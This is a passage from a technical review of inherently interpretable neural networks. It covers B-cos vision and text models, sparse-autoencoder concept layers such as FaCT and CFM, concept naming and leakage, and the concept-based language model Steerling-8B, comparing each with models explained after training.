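These networks are small by current standards. ViT-L, the largest size in the group's ImageNet experiments, has about 300 million weights, and nobody appears to have published a larger B-cos vision model. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose vision model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Systems built on top of that model, with its weights left unchanged, scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects, and 63.0 on ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel. Both results beat specialised systems. The B-cos experiments on ImageNet and CLIP measure classification, so their results can't be compared with these scores.

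*FaCT* says that B-cos models "extend to large-scale training schemes". The claim is fair for training methods, since the group has combined B-cos networks with both DINO pre-training and CLIP, but it isn't evidence that B-cos models scale to billions of weights.

Many users of large vision models never retrain them. In *CanViT* (2026), for example, researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each of five smaller DINOv3 models. Interpretability researchers can do something similar. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adds a small interpretable layer to a frozen DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and is more accurate than a simple classifier on the same model. *CFM* (2026) adds a concept layer to CLIP. These additions take much less computation than retraining a whole network, but they explain only the last stage of the decision. They don't show how the frozen model turned pixels into features, which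 B-cosification helps explain.

Engineers can also change the training and leave the architecture alone. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, adds a penalty that discourages a network from being sensitive to the background. The method uses the network's own gradients to identify the background, so nobody has to draw boxes. Accuracy was higher in all 20 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 points, though Shu did not repeat every run. Training took about 2.4 times as long and used twice the memory, but the finished network needs no extra computation. The explanations are still post-hoc, and the method doesn't make them add up exactly to the network's output. Even so, the result is awkward for the B-cos case, because it suggests that engineers can get better maps without losing accuracy or adding new units.

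Nearly all the figures on how B-cos networks affect accuracy and training come from Schiele's group. *COMIX* (2025) builds on the group's released ViT-L and used consumer graphics cards, so a finished B-cos model can be used without expensive hardware. Fine-tuning that model raised accuracy on a bird dataset from 70.0% to 74.1%, but both figures are for B-cos models, so they don't show how B-cos compares with a conventional network.

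Defenders of B-cos can fairly say that the remaining gap is mostly an engineering problem. When Arya and colleagues kept the weights at length one during conversion, three of the six transformers they tried beat the further-trained ordinary versions by 1.1 points. A very large model may not be needed either. Siméoni and colleagues trained a ViT-L to imitate DINOv3, their 7-billion-weight model, and it performed nearly as well on a variety of tasks. Arya and colleagues already trained the converted CLIP by imitation, so a B-cos ViT-L that imitates DINOv3 looks feasible.

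Sceptics can reply that nobody has shown it working, and that the accuracy loss has tended to be smallest where the ordinary network was furthest from its best. For someone choosing a general-purpose vision model today, the closest evidence is the CLIP conversion, which lost four to seven points of accuracy on everyday images. The half-point figure applies to ImageNet classifiers with roughly 75% to 78% accuracy and may not hold for the strongest models.

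## Does the approach extend to concepts and to language models?

A contribution map shows where in a photograph the evidence for a class came from, but not what the network recognised there. *FaCT* gives the example of a B-cos network that mistakes a basketball photograph for volleyball. The maps for the two classes don't show why. Rudin's complaint about heat maps applies here too. Schiele's group has tried to answer it with *concepts*, which are directions or units inside a network that stand for something people can name, such as a ball or a jersey.

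### Finding concepts in CLIP

Researchers often build concepts into a classifier with a *concept bottleneck*. The network first scores a list of named concepts, and a weighted sum of those scores determines the class. A person or, more recently, a language model has to write the list in advance, and the network may be unable to detect some of the concepts.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They looked for concepts that CLIP already uses and named them afterwards. Their tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active concepts from a large set. If a is the list of numbers with which CLIP summarises an image, the autoencoder computes

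c = ReLU(W_E a), then reconstruction = W_D c

Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and a, plus a penalty on the total activity in c. The list c is much longer than a, but the penalty keeps most entries of c at zero for any one image, so each entry tends to specialise. Training requires no labelled images.

Each concept has its own column in W_D, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. CLIP places words and images in the same space, so Rao and colleagues named each concept after the word closest to its column, chosen from 20,000 common English words. They trained a simple classifier on the concept activations. With a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, it reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's raw features. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, both scored 55.1%.

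Named concepts also let a user edit the classifier. Rao and colleagues trained one on bird photographs like those in Schiele's slides, where the background reveals the class. They then deleted every concept unrelated to birds, and accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds over land and from 71.3% to 86.6% on landbirds over water. When they deleted the bird concepts instead, both figures fell below 29%.

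The explanation starts at the concepts, however. How CLIP gets from pixels to "striped" or "asleep" remains as obscure as before.

### Tracing concepts back to pixels

*FaCT* closes that gap by putting the autoencoder inside a B-cos network. The researchers freeze a trained B-cos network, insert an autoencoder without biases at a chosen layer, and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers. Those layers therefore receive nothing that hasn't gone through the concepts. Since every part is dynamic linear, there are two exact sums:

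class score = sum of the concepts' contributions

concept activation = sum of the pixels' contributions

In the basketball photograph, concepts for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs added to both class scores, while two other concepts each added to only one score. This explains the mistake much better than a pair of heat maps would.

ImageNet accuracy was less than 3% lower than with the original B-cos networks. To check the contributions, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance. The top class score and the overall accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by the built-in contributions than when they used standard importance measures. At one fairly early layer, accuracy dropped sharply after only a few deletions, because a handful of concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts matter a lot to the network but don't help explain why it chose one class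 over another. The built-in ranking still did best when the researchers left these concepts in place.

They also measured whether a concept picks out similar things in different photographs by comparing the highlighted regions using DINOv2 features. The score rose from 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels to 0.37 for the new concepts. In a study, 38 volunteers found the new concepts easier to interpret than the channels. Adding pixel maps to the example photographs also helped, by about half a point out of five for early layers. But the published chart of this effect covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway.

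Like all B-cos sums, the exact sums have the weakness of treating the image-dependent matrices as fixed. They also treat the autoencoder's choice of concepts as fixed, although it too depends on the image. The autoencoder keeps only the 8, 16 or 32 strongest concepts at each position, so a pixel can help push a concept out of the list without receiving credit.

### Adding a layer to somebody else's model

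In 2026 Kai Wittenmayer, Schiele and three colleagues presented the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model for Vision, or *CFM*. It again uses ordinary CLIP, kept frozen, and applies the autoencoder to each of an image's 196 patches instead of to one summary of the image. A small added layer first smooths the patch features so that patches showing similar things have similar features. The autoencoder has 8,192 concepts, with about 12 active per patch during training. The researchers train the concepts in nested groups, so that the first ones must reconstruct the features roughly by themselves and the later ones add detail.

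This produces general and specific concepts, which the researchers link by how often they occur together. One concept becomes the parent of another if it is active in at least 75% of the cases where the other is, weighted by strength. "Motor car", for example, is linked to "alloy wheels". The links also improve the names, because a later concept encodes only what its parents leave out. The direction for baked potatoes was closest to "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, but adding the parent's direction for potatoes gave the right name.

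Because the concepts belong to patches, they can be used for more than classification. *CFM* averaged 41.3 on eight tests of labelling image regions, compared with 41.4 for the same smoothed CLIP without concepts. The researchers also attached a language model that writes captions and tried to remove objects from the captions by suppressing concepts. This worked for 78% of cats but only 24% of forks. Averaged over all images, suppressing concepts beat the simpler method of suppressing the direction of the word itself by five percentage points.

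| Model | What the design explains | What stays opaque | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | From concepts to class score | CLIP's route from pixels to concepts | 79.5%, against 80.2% without concepts |
| *FaCT* | From pixels to concepts to class score | How the image determines the matrices | Less than 3% below the original B-cos network |
| *CFM* | From patch concepts to class score | CLIP's route from pixels to patch features | 78.9%, against 80.2% without concepts |

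The Max Planck Institute's press release, *When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, 2026), accurately describes the new model as one that "adds an explanatory layer" to powerful existing models. That approach is hard to reconcile with the position Schiele's group took in 2022, when it proposed changing the network itself. Samek and colleagues recommend starting from the best available model and explaining it afterwards. The 2026 model keeps one part of the older position, because its classifier computes its answer from the concepts and no separate explainer has to infer how it did so.

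The heat maps depart further from the approach. They show which patches a concept is active in, but by CLIP's last layer each patch has absorbed information from the rest of the image, so a map can highlight a bird because of the water around it. *FaCT* lists enlarged heat maps of this sort among the "approximate visualizations" that its own pixel sums improve on. All four of its authors later co-wrote the 2026 paper with Wittenmayer.

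The group gained a lot of accuracy from the compromise. With SigLIP-2, a newer and larger alternative to CLIP, the concept model reached 86.2% on ImageNet, compared with 87.6% without concepts. A B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%. SigLIP-2 learned from far more data, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs, but the gap explains why a researcher would rather add a layer to such a model than retrain it. The group could restore the link to pixels by building the concept layer on its converted B-cos CLIP, but the result would inherit that model's loss of accuracy.

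### Do the concepts mean what their names suggest?

A concept's name can only be as good as the vocabulary it is chosen from. When Rao and colleagues removed the word "bridges" from their vocabulary, two bridge concepts became "prague" and "lisbon". In the basketball example from *FaCT*, an automatic naming method called the limbs concept "flexible" and the shirt concept "rugby", even though the researchers picked the best of three suggestions. Seeing "rugby" in the explanation of a basketball photograph could mislead a reader even if the concepts' contributions are added up correctly. *CFM* uses a much larger vocabulary, but some shapes and textures have no common word, and one of them was named "pigs knuckles".

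Concept naming has improved since the 2024 method. A GPT-5 mini judge checked whether each model's ten strongest concepts were in the photograph. Names from *CFM* passed this check 42.8 percentage points more often than randomly drawn names, compared with 20.4 points for names from the 2024 method. The parent-child links are less reliable than they first appear. The paper reports that 80% of them point the right way, but this covers only the 376 pairs, out of 1,000, in which a second AI judge found both concepts coherent and a clear direction between them.

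Even a good name for a concept can be incomplete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution is correct, but the label misdescribes what contributed. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

The bird experiment seems to contain such a leak. After Rao and colleagues deleted everything except bird concepts, the classifier recognised 91.4% of waterbirds on water but only 71.3% of waterbirds on land. If the remaining concepts described only birds, the background should hardly matter. The most likely explanation is that some "bird" concepts also respond to water. Information could also leak in *CFM*, because for the classification test the researchers switched off the threshold that limits how many concepts are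 active. Many weak activations can then together carry information that a short list of top concepts would not show.

Madsen and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different concepts. This problem applies to *FaCT* even though its sums are exact. Two autoencoders could split the same B-cos network's features into different lists of concepts, both with exact sums, and a user would see only one of the lists.

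Studies with people have been encouraging but narrow. Participants in a study by Rao and colleagues rated the team's concepts as more coherent than CLIP's own units, but concepts whose directions were far from any word did poorly. For *CFM*, paid online workers rated more than half of about 900 concepts as mostly or completely consistent. In these studies, people judged whether a set of pictures had a common theme and whether a name fit it. They didn't try to predict what the model would do or catch its mistakes, which are the tasks a doctor or an auditor would want an explanation for.

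### B-cos networks for text

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the original approach to language models. Schiele is not an author, but Sukrut Rao works at Schiele's institute and co-wrote the group's concept papers. The team started with BERT and two related models, which read a whole text at once and are mostly used to classify it. They removed all the biases, removed the activation functions from the final classification layers and replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers, setting B to 1.5. One round of fine-tuning then taught each model its task and adapted it to these changes. The resulting explanation shows exactly how much each *token*, a word or piece of a word, contributed to the class score.

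The tasks were sorting news by topic, detecting hate speech and judging whether film reviews were positive. BERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on the first two tasks and from 94.1% to 89.9% on the reviews. Extra training on unlabelled text before the task raised accuracy on the reviews to 91.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested each explanation by masking the tokens it ranked highest. The more the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over different amounts of masking, the better the explanation scored.

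| Task | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | Built-in explanation, B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The built-in explanations do best on all three tasks. As with images, part of the gain on news and reviews comes from changing the model, since post-hoc methods also do better on the B-cos version. In a text version of the grid pointing game, the researchers joined pieces of text from different classes and checked whether attribution fell on the right piece. The built-in explanations did best on news and hate speech, but on film reviews a post-hoc method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher (71.3 to 70.3). Five annotators found the built-in explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more often. That agreement may not count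 in the explanations' favor, because an accurate explanation of a bad decision should look wrong.

The hate-speech models gave positive labels too often to test examples containing the word "black". About 49% of these examples had a positive label in the dataset, but ordinary BERT labeled 53% of them positive, the B-cos version labeled 57% positive, and a version with B raised to 2.5 labeled 74% positive. Strong alignment pressure makes a model rely on fewer words, and in this dataset some of those words were misleading. The B-cos design made the problem worse, although its built-in explanations also make the problem easier to spot.

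### Why generating text is harder

A classifier makes one choice from a short list, while a text generator chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and its earlier choices become part of the input. Most of an exact sum for one token may come from the token before it, which then needs its own explanation. People also usually want to know why a model made a claim, and a claim spans many tokens.

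Madsen and colleagues raise a more technical difficulty with measuring what a word contributed. A method has to compare the text with a version without that word. Most language models learn only to predict the next token, so they never learn how to handle a missing word, and their response to a blank may be meaningless.

Their answer is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so a blank is something it has met countless times in training. It generates text in blocks, filling in the tokens within each block in any order. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the model's internal state into three parts, and the score of each possible token is an exact sum of what they contribute:

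token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The team used language models to tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into about 33,700 named concepts, and then labelled a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with them. Training rewards the model for activating the right named concepts, discourages unnamed concepts from duplicating them, and randomly drops the remainder so that the model doesn't come to depend on it. The team acknowledges that without such measures, the remainder could make up most of the sum, which would still be exact but useless as an explanation.

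This explains only the last step by design. The large transformer that produces the internal state is still opaque, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. To find which input words mattered, they use integrated gradients, the same post-hoc method that B-cos papers use as a baseline, though the trained blank gives it a sounder starting point. They also retrieve similar training texts but don't claim that those texts caused the output. Steerling-8B is structurally closer to *CFM* than to a B-cos network, except that its concepts shape the whole model from the start of training.

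The team checked the names by showing nine people the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of five and the human-written ones 3.50. This is good evidence that the labels suit the training text. The study didn't test whether the model's internal variable for "sports" contains only sports.

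The most useful evidence of how the concept layer affects performance comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone, because the models also differ in training data and method. Still, an 8-billion-weight model that writes text is far beyond anything built with B-cos layers, and it supports the general claim that engineers can train a model for explanations without severely reducing its performance.

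Leading laboratories still mostly interpret their language models after training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team is turning to work that can improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
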